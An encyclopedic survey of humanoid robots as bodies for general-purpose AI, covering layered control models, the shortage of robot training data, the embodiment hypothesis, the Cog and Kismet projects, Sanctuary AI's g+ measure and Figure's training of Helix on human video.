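# Humanoid robots as bodies for general-purpose AI

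## What humanoid robots are and what is claimed for them

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, with a torso, two arms and usually a head, on legs or wheels. For decades engineers built such machines mostly as research platforms and showpieces. Companies now fit them with general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, including ones it was not specifically trained for. They offer these robots as workers or household helpers that could take on whatever job comes up. Some researchers go further and think that AI needs a humanlike body to become general or to come to share human values. Others think that the human shape slows the work down, endangers bystanders or misleads people about what the machine is.

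### From fixed torsos to walking machines

Usage of the word is loose. A trade guide, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), asks only for a broadly human body, "often" with two legs, and its list of makers includes a wheeled model from the Chinese company Galbot. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, are stricter. Their full humanoid has a torso, a head and neck that carry sensors, two arms that can work on one object together, two walking legs, and hands that can shift an object within the grasp. It does not need a realistic face. They then sort the machines that meet only part of this definition into classes:

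| Class | Base | Stairs and uneven ground | Human size | Torso and arms | Dexterous hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Static | Fixed | No | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| M-Wheel | Wheels | No | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| M-Biped | Legs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| M-Full | Legs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The classes matter because the arguments for humanoids do not all apply to the same machine. Researchers can use a wheeled robot with good hands to show that human tools suit robots, but they need a walking robot to learn anything about stairs. If that walking robot has only simple grippers, it would not let them test the claim about tools. Liu and colleagues therefore ask researchers who test a partial humanoid to name its class and say how far their results apply to a full humanoid.

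### How a humanoid turns an order into movement

When someone tells a humanoid robot to carry bowls to the counter, a common design divides the work among three pieces of software that run at very different speeds.

The top level is a reasoning model, usually a language model. A language model is a large AI model with no body of its own, trained mainly on text and now also on images and computer use. It receives the order and a camera picture and produces the next action, such as walking to the table where the bowls are, but it does not plan the footsteps or control the joints.

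A second model, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns that step into movement. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers make one by taking a language model that can already interpret images and training it on robot data. Google's RT-2, from 2023, was the first. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, RT-2 output a short string of whole numbers for each camera image, giving the gripper's target position, its angle, and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. Even the smallest version produced only about five actions a second, when fifty would be ideal, so the arm jerked. Newer models produce a "chunk" of up to fifty actions at once.

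Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write such a model as a policy, π(Aₜ | oₜ). Here oₜ is the input at time t (images, the instruction, and the robot's readings of its own joints), Aₜ is the chunk of coming actions, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk. Where a separate reasoning model sits above, the policy splits into two factors:

π_high(zₜ | images so far, instruction) × π_low(Aₜ | current image, joint readings, zₜ)

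The term zₜ is the intermediate goal that one model passes to the other. In this scheme, the model that moves the arms receives only zₜ, not the instruction. Depending on the system, zₜ is either an English phrase or a list of numbers that people can't interpret by reading it.

The third piece keeps the robot upright. A robot arm on a bench doesn't need it, but on a humanoid, lifting a bowl shifts the balance and taking a step changes what the hands can reach. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's account of its own system, describes three layers. System 2 reasons slowly about goals, System 1 sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and System 0 sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second to handle balance and contact. According to Figure's earlier post, *Helix*, the system is layered because models that understand language and images are general but slow, while the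 networks that drive robots are fast but narrow.

Designs differ in how they divide control into layers. In *HEX* (2026), an academic system, the VLA moves the arms and hands directly and sends commands for the lower body to a faster balance controller. SENTINEL, a research model, converts language directly into joint movements. The middle layer can also be something other than a VLA. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 models control robot arms by planning the task, then writing and running control code. A general model used this way depends on its harness, the software that passes it observations and gives it tools for acting. A ready-made skill such as "grasp the object" can be one of those tools.

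In all the layered designs, most of the robot's knowledge about bowls and counters comes from the reasoning model or from the language model inside the VLA. That model learned it from text and pictures before it was used to control a robot.

### Teleoperation and the shortage of robot data

Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. Companies use it to complete jobs the software cannot do alone and to record training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) compares the recording work to puppeteering. A trainer steers every motion of the robot as it repeatedly folds a towel, while the system stores the position of each motor alongside the video. These recordings have to be made deliberately, whereas text accumulates because people write for their own purposes. Google's staff steered 13 robots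 through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months to collect training data for RT-2.

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data. *HumanScale* (2026), a paper on training robots from video of people, puts all public robot data at roughly 20,000 hours, a little over two years of continuous recording, and estimates that a single lab may privately hold as much. It says the data grows slowly because each hour requires a robot, a control rig, a trained operator, a staged scene and upkeep, and even a low-cost station costs about $20,000. Humanoid data is even scarcer than data for arms on a bench, since teleoperating a whole body costs more and recordings of movements that keep the robot balanced are rare.

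Goldberg concludes that at current rates a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away, which is more a provocation than a forecast. It assumes that data collection never speeds up and that a robot needs as much data of its own as a chatbot has text, whereas a VLA starts with what its language model already contains. But the data shortage is real, and it limits generality most. A household robot will have to work in kitchens that nobody has recorded. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the system had no specific training for the setting or the task, and a robot that has seen little variety is poorly prepared for such a test.

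Developers therefore look for substitutes. Goldberg writes that simulation works well for walking and flying but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The other substitute is recordings of people. In its *GEN-1* post, the company Generalist reports over half a million hours of data from wearable devices on people during ordinary activities. Such recordings are far cheaper than teleoperation, but human hands differ from robot hands. According to the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), most first-person video contains no robot commands, and developers still have to work out how human movements map onto a given robot.

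### The usual case for the shape, and the usual case against it

One argument for giving robots a human shape is that people made doors, stairs, shelves, cars and tools to fit human bodies, so a robot of the same size and reach can use them without modification. *Yes, We Do Want Humanoid Robots*, an essay on the blog Pointers Gone Wild, points out that a wheeled robot cannot climb into a taxi to get itself repaired and will struggle to unplug a cable under a desk. The essay guesses that wheels might save 20% of the cost and finds this too little to make up for what the buyer loses. It also argues that a robot can copy a person more easily if its limbs are arranged like a person's. Liu and colleagues make the same argument, and hold that most other kinds of robot can make little use of recordings of human activity.

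Against this stands the whole record of industrial automation. If a job is the same every time, a machine built for that job will almost always be cheaper, faster and more reliable, and a factory arm can repeat one motion millions of times. The human shape also has running costs. A humanoid spends energy on balance even when it stands idle, which a wheeled machine does not, and it has to survive falls. Goldberg draws a practical moral: put specialised robots to work first, in jobs such as parcel sorting, and let the data they collect lead gradually to general ones. (He co-founded a company that makes parcel-sorting robots.)

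Both sides can be right, since one is talking about variable work and the other about fixed work. But this exchange tends to leave out a more difficult competitor for the walking humanoid, the M-Wheel machine, which has the same arms and AI but doesn't need to balance on two feet. Both robots can use the same shelves and tools, so these give the walking robot no advantage, and the case for legs rests on stairs, kerbs and tight corners.

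### Four claims that need different evidence

People who favour humanoids often move between four claims as though they were one:

1. General intelligence needs some body.
2. A human shape in particular makes a robot easier to train or more useful.
3. Humanoids are a good way to bring AI to the public.
4. A human shape helps people and AI understand each other's values.

None of these claims implies another. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, distinguishes some of them in its list of purposes for giving an AI a body: to act in the physical world, to gain users' trust and, more speculatively, to learn as humans do.

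**General intelligence needs some body.** This is the embodiment hypothesis, which underlies the research robot Cog and the company Sanctuary AI. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. The usual reason given for the hypothesis is grounding, the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things in the world they stand for. Generalist holds that "all the knowledge on Wikipedia" can make sense to a machine only through physical experience. Evidence for the hypothesis would be a class of problems that bodiless systems keep failing at however large they grow, but can solve after training through a body. A bodiless system that matched people in all areas, including on questions about how objects behave, would be strong evidence against it. A capable humanoid would not settle the question by itself if its understanding came from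 a language model trained on text. The hypothesis also doesn't favour arms and legs, since a cart with a camera has a body too. It becomes hard to test if embodiment is defined too broadly. Fung and colleagues count on-screen avatars and AI glasses as embodied, a definition that leaves few bodiless systems for comparison.

One claim is that **a human shape makes a robot easier to train or more useful**. Testing it requires a comparison between bodies. Researchers could give a humanoid and a wheeled robot the same model and the same recordings of people, then see whether the humanoid needs less robot data to learn a task. They could also put both to work in an ordinary building and compare how many jobs each finishes for its price. If video of people trains a pair of arms on a bench equally well, the advantage comes from the video rather than the human shape. Companies most often publish results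 that show a humanoid doing a task well with no other body for comparison, which is weak evidence for the claim.

**Humanoids are a good way to bring AI to the public.** This claim is about people and markets, so even a very well-engineered robot could fail to bear it out. Households would support the claim if they kept using such machines after the novelty had gone, for work the machines do themselves, at a price and level of risk the owners accept. Evidence against it would include injuries, frequent need for a remote operator, or people getting most of the same help from a phone. There is little evidence so far. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no confirmed customer delivery of 1X's NEO, a humanoid on pre-order for American homes, by the end of November 2026.

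**A human shape helps people and AI understand each other's values.** This claim covers both how well people understand the robot and how well the robot learns from people. The first can be measured by legibility, the degree to which an onlooker can infer a robot's goal from its behaviour, early and correctly. The shape helps if onlookers predict a humanoid's next move sooner and more accurately than a plainer machine's. Trust is not a substitute for this measure, because people can trust a machine they have misread. Liu and colleagues warn that a human-like look leads users to credit a robot with understanding and social skill that it may lack. This is anthropomorphism, attributing human thoughts, feelings or abilities to something that is not human. If the shape produces more anthropomorphism than accurate prediction, the claim fails for people's understanding of the robot. For the robot's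 learning, an advocate would have to show that it picks up human values better by living among people in a human-shaped body than it could by other means. One alternative, which even a single arm on a bench can use, is a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language against which a robot's model checks what it is about to do.

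## Cog and Sanctuary AI: building a human-shaped robot to build a mind

The claim that general intelligence needs a body is about as old as the electronic computer, and two projects have tried to act on it by building human-shaped robots. In the 1990s Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a robot called Cog, hoping to learn how people come to understand the world through their bodies. Four technology veterans founded the company Sanctuary AI in 2018. It put its AI into a humanoid so that the AI could do people's jobs, and proposed to judge the AI's intelligence by that work.

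### Turing's two routes

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery", a paper on how one might build a thinking machine. His most direct proposal was to copy a person part by part. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, an essay written in 2011 and posted in 2025, Brooks quotes the parts Turing proposed: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", which are roughly motorised hands. With the technology of the day the computer would be enormous, so it would stay in one place and control the body from a distance. Brooks remarks that dozens of laboratories were doing almost exactly this in 2011, with their robots' brains in racks of computers.

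Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical. He thought it better to see what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, and suggested five fields: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games, translation and mathematics took up much of AI research in its first decade, although many early researchers did not know the paper, which came out only in 1970.

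Brooks presents Turing as an early advocate of building bodies, which is partly right. Turing thought that a machine copied from a whole person, his "sure" route, would succeed. The embodiment hypothesis adds that a machine without a body would fail. Turing did not claim this, and he recommended trying to build such a machine. Brooks also took from Turing's paper the idea of "cultural search", which mattered more for Cog. Turing meant that people develop much of their intelligence through dealings with other people. To learn this way, a machine has to spend time among people, and they have to know how to deal with it.

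Later writers have made a stronger argument than Turing's. In outline it runs:

1. Every system that people agree is generally intelligent has a body.
2. Its body was essential to its intelligence, because sensing and acting gave its concepts their meaning.
3. Nothing else, including text written by others, can give concepts their meaning.
4. So a machine without a body cannot be generally intelligent.
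5. Different bodies give rise to different concepts.
6. So a machine that is to think like a person needs a body like a person's.

The first four steps make up the embodiment hypothesis. The last two turn it into an argument for humanoids, and many people who accept the hypothesis do not accept those steps.

### Does a mind need a body because every known mind has one?

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of a workshop on neuroscience and AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They reason that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent are people and other animals, all of which have bodies. They add that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans.

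The fact that every known intelligent animal has a body is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence requires one. Evolution produces only organisms, which all have bodies, so it could not have produced a bodiless mind even if such minds are possible. Every intelligent animal also uses oxygen and grew from a cell, but that doesn't show that a thinking machine must do the same. The octopus also weakens the case for a human shape, since it is intelligent but has eight arms and no skeleton.

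So the argument depends on what a body contributes and whether anything else could contribute it. *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. One kitten could move about and control a carousel, while another received the same visual input without controlling anything. Only the active kitten's vision developed normally, which is good evidence that a young animal needs to act to learn to see. But both kittens had bodies, and the passive one lacked control over what it saw. A program that issues commands on a computer and observes the results has some control of that kind.

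Paolo and colleagues might not object, because they count as embodied anything that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and learns from them. Their example is an intelligent router that manages traffic in a telecommunications network. They also consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because recommendation systems keep learning from what users do. This definition is so broad that it gives engineers no reason to build a robot.

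Kremelberg (2019) argues in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence* that general intelligence requires a body in the ordinary sense, and that an artificial body should be as similar as possible to a human one. He cites findings that people use the same sensory and motor areas of the brain to understand language as they do to deal with the physical world. He also relies on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who hold that people build abstract concepts out of basic ones about the body and how it moves. On this account, grounding the word "chair" requires the ability to recognise chairs reliably and respond to them appropriately, which takes physical skill.

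Kremelberg's evidence comes from brains that developed inside bodies. It helps explain how humans understand language, but leaves open whether a different system could do it differently. He partly concedes this, writing that if bodily experience is not the only way to give meaning to a machine's symbols, it may at least be an efficient one. Experiments could settle this more modest claim. He argues for a human body in particular by suggesting that even a concept like happiness might differ from one kind of body to another. If so, a machine with a different kind of body would have different concepts from ours, but it could still be intelligent.

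The Foresight Institute essay *is robo habilis a gateway to intelligence* distinguishes between a body and the mental machinery for controlling one, which Kremelberg does not. It argues that a mind needs the machinery, which it uses to imagine and predict, but not the body, since a paraplegic's words still have meaning for him. According to the essay, engineers could certainly build that machinery without a humanoid, though there are practical reasons for using one. But many paralysed people learned to move before they lost the ability, and nearly all can still see, hear and move something. The example therefore shows that understanding can survive the loss of much bodily control, but not that it could begin without any.

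*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) addresses the hardest part of the argument, which is whether text can stand in for experience. Tan and Jaiswal define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an autonomous machine that learns and reasons at least as well as people across a broad range of tasks and environments. They argue that a sentence gives only one interpretation of a situation and leaves most of it out. Someone who says "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that it has been cooked, that it is clean and that the eater's religion allows it. Any explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on the fact that other people have eaten bananas of that colour without harm.

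The banana example weakens their argument. The answer draws on bodily experience, but the speaker can use it even though it belongs to other people. Most people who avoid poisonous mushrooms, for instance, have never eaten one. If secondhand experience is good enough, somebody must once have had a body to acquire the knowledge, but the machine that uses it doesn't need one.

Tan and Jaiswal also consider the objection that controlling limbs is a matter for robotics and that AGI concerns only high-level learning, planning and reasoning. They answer that one could use the same reasoning to remove vision and language from AGI, until only abstract planning remained. They add that abstract planning does not work, because a route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can carry the load. A planner does need such facts, but it can look them up, as a dispatcher planning lorry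 routes does with a list of bridge heights. The argument therefore shows that a general intelligence needs knowledge of bodies, which falls short of showing that it needs a body of its own. Critics of the hypothesis reply that a language model with access to cameras and tools already has enough contact with the world.

According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue in *Nature* that today's AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. If they are right, the embodiment hypothesis is false as it stands, because these systems have no bodies. Fellous and colleagues have a possible answer. They write that language models may already be showing "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the way to the "actual" kind.

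This answer can't be refuted unless its defenders name something that the simulated kind cannot do. Fellous and colleagues name continual learning. People update their memories every day, but a language model stops learning after its long training run because using it does not change its internal weights. Attempts to make it keep learning tend to damage what it learned earlier. This is a real deficit of memory, but arms and legs would not repair it, since a robot whose network stays fixed after training has the same problem.

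The hypothesis is therefore still open, and the general arguments for it are weaker than their titles suggest. A better test is to build a robot and see whether it learns anything from its body.

### Cog: learning through a body

Brooks's group began building Cog in 1993. In *Humanoid Robots*, an article from about 2002, Brooks explains that the robot started as a tool for understanding how humans represent the world. The early plans, which he published with Lynn Stein in 1994, built on Lakoff and Johnson's idea that all understanding rests on the bodily experience of childhood. Children feel the warmth of their parents' bodies when they receive affection, so adults speak of greeting someone warmly. Parents are both important and large, so people call an important day a big day. People walk forwards, so they speak of the future as ahead and the past as behind. If concepts form this way, a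 robot needs a body that gives it similar experiences in order to share them.

Cog's body could give it only some of these experiences. It had a torso, two arms, simple hands and a moving head, but no legs, which would place it in the M-Static class of Liu and colleagues' scheme. It could not walk towards anything, so it lacked the experience behind the metaphor for time, and it also had no parents. Turing had foreseen this general problem in 1948, when he wrote that his robot would have no contact with food, sex or sport.

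Another reason for a human shape was that people already know how to teach other people. Swinson and Bruemmer (2000), in *Expanding Frontiers of Humanoid Robotics*, report that a growing number of roboticists saw the human form as an excellent platform for learning by interaction. A trainer would show the robot how to turn a crank, and the robot would copy the action and ask to see it again if necessary. The robot has to know what to copy. If the trainer coughs while turning the crank, the robot should leave out the cough. People use glances, gestures and tone of voice to show each other what matters, so a robot that learns from them needs to follow these cues and, ideally, give them.

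Much of perception and motor control remained unsolved, and Brooks and his colleagues came to think that social interaction had to come before any explicit use of metaphor. Social interaction depends on emotion, facial expression and eye movement. To study it, they built Kismet, a companion to Cog, in the late 1990s. Kismet was only a head and neck, with four cameras, movable eyebrows, ears, lips and a jaw, and 17 motors to move them.

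Both robots moved their eyes much as people do, and at comparable speeds. Their eyes could jump from one target to another, follow a moving object smoothly, and hold their gaze steady while the head turned, though the cameras captured much less detail than human eyes. The robots judged depth by how far the two eyes turned inwards to look at the same point. They could also find a human face and estimate where the person was looking to within three to five degrees.

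One attention system controlled where the robots looked. It detected skin colour, bright colours and fast movement in the camera image, weighted these features according to what the robot was doing, and turned the eyes towards the spot that scored highest. A habituation signal then gradually lowered that spot's score until the robot looked at something new. Each robot ran on more than a dozen computers, with no central program. Their actions were coordinated because the direction of the eyes determined the input they all received, and that input determined which behaviours became active.

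Visitors could use this system without knowing about it. Cynthia Breazeal, a member of the group, asked people to draw the robot's attention to various objects. They typically held the object in front of the robot, shook it and moved it where they wanted, as they might with a child, and the robot's eyes followed. In other sessions, she sat people in front of Kismet and told them to talk to it. Kismet understood no words, but it could classify the melody of a voice as praising, prohibiting, soothing or asking for attention, and it answered in random strings of English sounds. Most people could still tell when it was their turn to speak, and some talked to it for a long time. One man told the robot to look at his watch as he raised his wrist and tapped the watch face, and the tapping was enough to make Kismet look.

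Brooks reports that Kismet and its visitors often interrupted each other at the start of a session and much less often after a few minutes. The improvement came entirely from the people, who had adapted to Kismet's slow replies.

These experiments are useful evidence about people. A face and moving eyes let an untrained person see what a robot is attending to and redirect it within seconds, and it takes little to keep a person talking to a machine that understands none of the conversation. The experiments offer almost no evidence for the embodiment hypothesis, because the engineers had built in the abilities that made the sessions work. Brooks's article describes no concept that either robot formed from its bodily experience, and no comparison with the same software in a plainer machine.

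Cog learned some physical skills from people. Swinson, who worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Bruemmer mention playing with a slinky and using a hammer. They expected that military commanders would one day be able to give the robot tasks nobody had foreseen. But they admitted that results in the field came slowly and that humanoids of this kind were inefficient at most tasks and needed intensive training. They saw the body as a basic difficulty, because a humanoid with more joints can move in more ways, which makes it harder to narrow the possible movements enough for the robot to learn. If the designer narrows them too much, what the robot learns does not extend to other tasks. For this reason, many of the most agile humanoids of 2000 followed fixed programs or had a person controlling them through a virtual-reality interface, rather than learning their movements.

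By about 2002 the group was using both Cog and Kismet to study social interaction, and Brooks was no longer sure that robots should look human. He described two possibilities and called the question open. Humanoids might be a "necessary but passing phase", in which researchers learned how people and machines can signal to each other and then applied the lessons to machines with more practical shapes. A driverless truck at a crossroads, for example, could negotiate who goes first without having a face. Or humanoids might become common, either because someone discovered a real advantage in the shape or because people had got used to them, much as the VHS video format beat Betamax without being better.

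He has since become more sceptical of humanoids, but he has not abandoned the idea that intelligence needs a body. In his 2011 essay he still described learning through social robots as a rich source of ideas, and wrote that his work of the previous 25 years had been based on embodiment and cultural search. In 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that current humanoids would not learn to use their hands well, however much investors spent on training. These positions are compatible because intelligence could require a body without requiring a human-shaped one.

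### Sanctuary AI: intelligence as the ability to work

Tan and Jaiswal have another argument for bodies that does not depend on how intelligence comes about. They point out that there is no agreed test for AGI, so whether a machine has it will come down to whether experts are convinced. Chess programs and language models that pass law exams have not convinced them. Doing well on written tests of common sense would probably persuade some. Tan and Jaiswal think the most convincing demonstration would be a robot that learns and performs a wide range of everyday tasks in the real world over a long period. This would be a demanding test because events happen in real time, conditions keep changing and no task is ever quite the same twice.

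As a prediction about experts, this has already proved too strong, because Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks did not wait for the robot. It is still sensible advice on testing, provided that testers can tell why the robot fails. Sanctuary AI had trouble telling why its own robot failed.

According to ASME's *AI-Powered Robots Offer Promise to Public-Facing Industries*, the company's stated mission was to create the world's first human-like intelligence in general-purpose robots. Its sixth-generation robot, Phoenix, had a humanoid body and a control system called Carbon, which a spokesperson said mimicked parts of the human brain such as memory, sight, sound and touch. Two of the founders, Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose, described the plan in a 2023 paper, *Building and Testing a General Intelligence Embodied in a Humanoid Robot*. They reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should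 be able to do most economically valuable work, so building one would be both a scientific achievement and a good business. The plan had four components: the robot, the control software, a score called g+ meant to measure human-like intelligence in humanoid robots, and an evolutionary algorithm for raising the score.

The idea of testing a machine by giving it a job comes from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his 2005 proposal to replace Turing's conversational test with an "employment test", which a program would pass by doing the jobs people ordinarily do. Progress would be the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform. This test is harder to pass by charm than a conversation is, and it also measures partial success, such as a machine's ability to do a tenth of all jobs.

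OpenAI's charter, like Sanctuary's measure, ties intelligence to paid work, defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that this assumes other kinds of work are less valuable. A machine's ability to look after a sick relative at home might not count until someone paid for the service. The paper also argues that a definition of AGI should stay neutral on whether a machine has to work in a human-like way. Sanctuary's measure was for humanoids, so it assumed a human-like body.

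### What g+ could measure

Sanctuary based its description of work on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what more than 1,000 occupations require of workers. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) explains that O\*NET includes 52 work abilities in four categories: cognitive, physical, psychomotor and sensory. Noticing that something is about to go wrong is a cognitive ability, adjusting a machine's controls quickly to an exact position is a psychomotor one, and judging how far away an object is is a sensory one. Which of these a test draws on may not matter much for a human worker, but different engineers may be responsible for each in a robot, and a combined score will not show which of them succeeded.

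Rose's own figures show how much this matters. In Rose's *"How to Create a GPR" Part 3*, a company post about designing a general-purpose robot, he writes that more than 98% of occupations require dexterous hands, that about 65% require mobility, and that "roughly 20% of them" require two legs. Suppose that engineers had a perfect artificial mind, able to learn any job, and placed it in four different bodies. On Rose's figures, the share of occupations it could enter would be at most:

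| Body | What it lacks | Occupations still open |
|---|---|---|
| Legs but no dexterous hands | Hands | Under 2% |
| Dexterous hands on a fixed base | Mobility | About 35% |
| Dexterous hands on wheels | Legs | About 80 to 87% |
| Dexterous hands and legs | None of these | Up to 100% |

(The range for wheels is there because Rose's 20% could refer to all occupations or only to those that require mobility.)

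The mind is the same in every row, yet by Nilsson's fraction it would seem to become more than forty times as intelligent when it received a better body. This is not necessarily a problem for a company that sells labour, because its customers care whether the work gets done. But the fraction cannot be used as a measure of mind, and neither can any other score that counts jobs or physical abilities in the same way.

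The figures also help explain why Sanctuary worked on hands first, when most makers of humanoids started with walking. Sanctuary AI's *"How to Create a GPR" Part 1* gives two reasons: people who use wheelchairs hold all sorts of jobs, and two-legged robots had existed for decades without doing much useful work. Rose still rules out a wheeled base for a truly general robot, though by his own numbers wheels would exclude at most a fifth of occupations.

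Sanctuary AI's 98% figure for hands describes how people do their jobs today, and it overstates how many jobs would require a machine to have hands. The company takes its definition of fine manipulation from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which includes any work done mainly with the fingers, and typing would seem to qualify. Rose wants a robot that can be "anything from an accountant to a zoologist". A human accountant needs fingers to use a spreadsheet, but software can change the spreadsheet directly.

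Sanctuary's human pilots controlled the robot's hands with their own, wearing gloves that let them feel what its fingers touched. New Atlas could not tell from the company's videos whether a robot was acting by itself, and quoted the company's admission that people were teleoperating the robots in most of its "Robots Doing Stuff" videos. When a pilot is in control, a good result shows that the robot's hands are capable of the task, but not that the robot could do it without a person.

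Pilots could have made the measure more informative. Suppose a robot passes 80 of 100 tests with a human pilot and 20 under its own software. The body can pass at least 80, so the software accounts for the gap of 60. Even the pilot failed the other 20, which suggests a limit in the hands, the sensors or the connection between pilot and robot. Separate scores would show whether the software or the body had improved, which a single score combining piloted and unpiloted results cannot.

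The problem gets worse if engineers use the score to guide development. Swinson and Bruemmer describe an evolutionary algorithm as starting with a pool of candidate programs, then recombining and altering them to produce better generations. The score determines which programs count as better. If more sensitive fingertips add more points than better planning does, the fingertips will improve but the planning may not. Gildert and Rose reported current and earlier g+ scores for their own systems, which could show whether Sanctuary's robots were getting better at Sanctuary's tests. To compare them with other machines, another laboratory would have to give those machines the same tests.

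Other evaluators have avoided some of these difficulties. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, assessed what robots could do without human control, using whichever robot performed best on each task, whether a humanoid, a single arm or a platform on wheels. This removes the pilot and gives no advantage to a human shape, though the quality of the hardware still affects the result. *The Tong Test* proposes to examine an AI through physical and social interaction in a virtual environment that can generate unlimited tasks. The evaluator can give every AI the same body there, so differences between them come from the software. However, this does not test the AI in the real world, and Tan and Jaiswal wanted a body so that an AI could be tested there.

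Cog depended more than Phoenix did on the hypothesis that human concepts grow out of bodily experience. Brooks's group built Cog because they thought this was true, and if it is wrong, the original reason for the robot disappears. Sanctuary did not need it to be true. If a language model trained only on text had done most jobs well through Phoenix, the score would have been excellent and the business plan would have worked, even though the model had learned nothing through the robot's body.

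Sanctuary also used human shape to make people comfortable, a goal separate from making the robot more intelligent. Employees stood in a virtual room with simulated robots and adjusted the robots' height and proportions until they liked them. Rose reports that men, on average, felt threatened by robots taller than themselves, and women did not. The designers settled on a body that looked competent without being intimidating, and gave it imperfections to make it endearing.

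In April 2024, Sanctuary AI announced a partnership with the car-parts maker Magna, whose factories were to use its robots (Wang, 2024, *Sanctuary AI Humanoid Bots Will Be Used in Magna Car Parts Factories*). The company's stated ambition was still human-like intelligence for all kinds of work. A car-parts factory is a reasonable place to earn money towards that goal but a poor place to test it, because much of the work is repetitive.

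## Figure's Helix 2.5: does a human shape let robots learn from people?

Sanctuary's pilots passed on their skill through a robot, so every hour of teaching required a robot as well as a person. The Californian company Figure wants to collect training data without the robot. It pays people to film themselves doing chores and trains Helix, the software that controls its humanoids, on the recordings.

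The plan depends on the robot's human shape. People do far more physical work than robots do, and anyone with a phone can film it. A robot with a head, two arms and five-fingered hands sees a sink from about the same height as a person and can reach into it in about the same way. Figure's *Project Go-Big* bases its case for humanoids on this similarity in viewpoint and movement. Human video needs more translation to suit a robot with a different body, and translation loses detail. If this is right, the human shape offers a way around the shortage of robot data, regardless of whether robots need to climb stairs.

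In an early result, Figure's walking robots could find their way through cluttered rooms after training only on first-person video of people. But a person's path across a room is useful to any robot that can follow it, on legs or wheels. The result is therefore weak evidence that a human shape helps robots learn from people, and work with the hands is a harder test of that idea.

### From a film of a person to the movement of a robot

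If a man makes his bed wearing a head-mounted camera, the video contains no motor commands, so developers need several steps to turn it into robot movement.

*Introducing Index* describes how Figure first selects films for Index, its dataset of human behaviour. Software screens out films with poor image quality or irrelevant content, and analysts check samples of each user's uploads for attempts to cheat. Another program discards clips that nearly duplicate ones already in the collection. Figure then rebalances the rest so that common chores don't swamp rare ones, and captions each film at several levels of detail.

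When Figure announced Index, people in 108 countries had downloaded the recording app 264,000 times and uploaded more than 16 million videos, for which the company had paid $15 million. Thirty minutes of video arrived every second, or 43,200 hours a day before filtering. That is about twice the 20,000 hours that *HumanScale* estimated for all public robot data. The data is also varied, with 116 different environments in every 1,000 hours.

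The next step is to work out how the person moved. With ordinary video, software has to estimate where the hands were in each frame and how the camera was moving. Motion capture, which tracks a performer's body in a studio, is more exact but covers fewer places. *Request Access to ModalityNet Dataset*, the entry page for one such collection, lists 132 performers filmed at 90 frames a second. The collection stores their poses as a skeleton of 55 joints. Users still have to convert the movements for their own robot and check the result.

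Engineers call that conversion retargeting. A common method looks, at each moment, for the joint angles q that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₖ wₖ ‖fₖ(q) − s·xₖ‖²

Here xₖ is the position of one point on the person, such as a wrist or a fingertip, and fₖ(q) is where the matching point on the robot would be if its joints were at the angles q. The factor s allows for a difference in size, and wₖ sets how much each point matters. The search must also stay within the limits of the robot's joints. A good humanoid can bring the sum close to zero. A robot with a two-fingered gripper has no point to match a person's ring finger, so its engineers drop that term and keep the wrist and the pinch. This loses almost nothing for picking up a toy, but it could matter a good deal for turning a coin in the fingers.

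Retargeting gives a path for the joints, but a movement that kept the man upright may topple a robot whose weight is distributed differently. In Helix 02, the model before Helix 2.5, a small network called System 0 handled balance. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, converted to the robot's joints. It did this entirely in simulation, running over 200,000 virtual environments at once and varying the conditions so that the network would also work on a real floor.

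Developers train the main model last, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from all the recordings to predict the next movement. In fine-tuning, they adjust it for one chore using a much smaller dataset.

### Thirty rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing chores in them "without any new training". The robots used the Helix 2.5 model. Figure ran and scored the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review.

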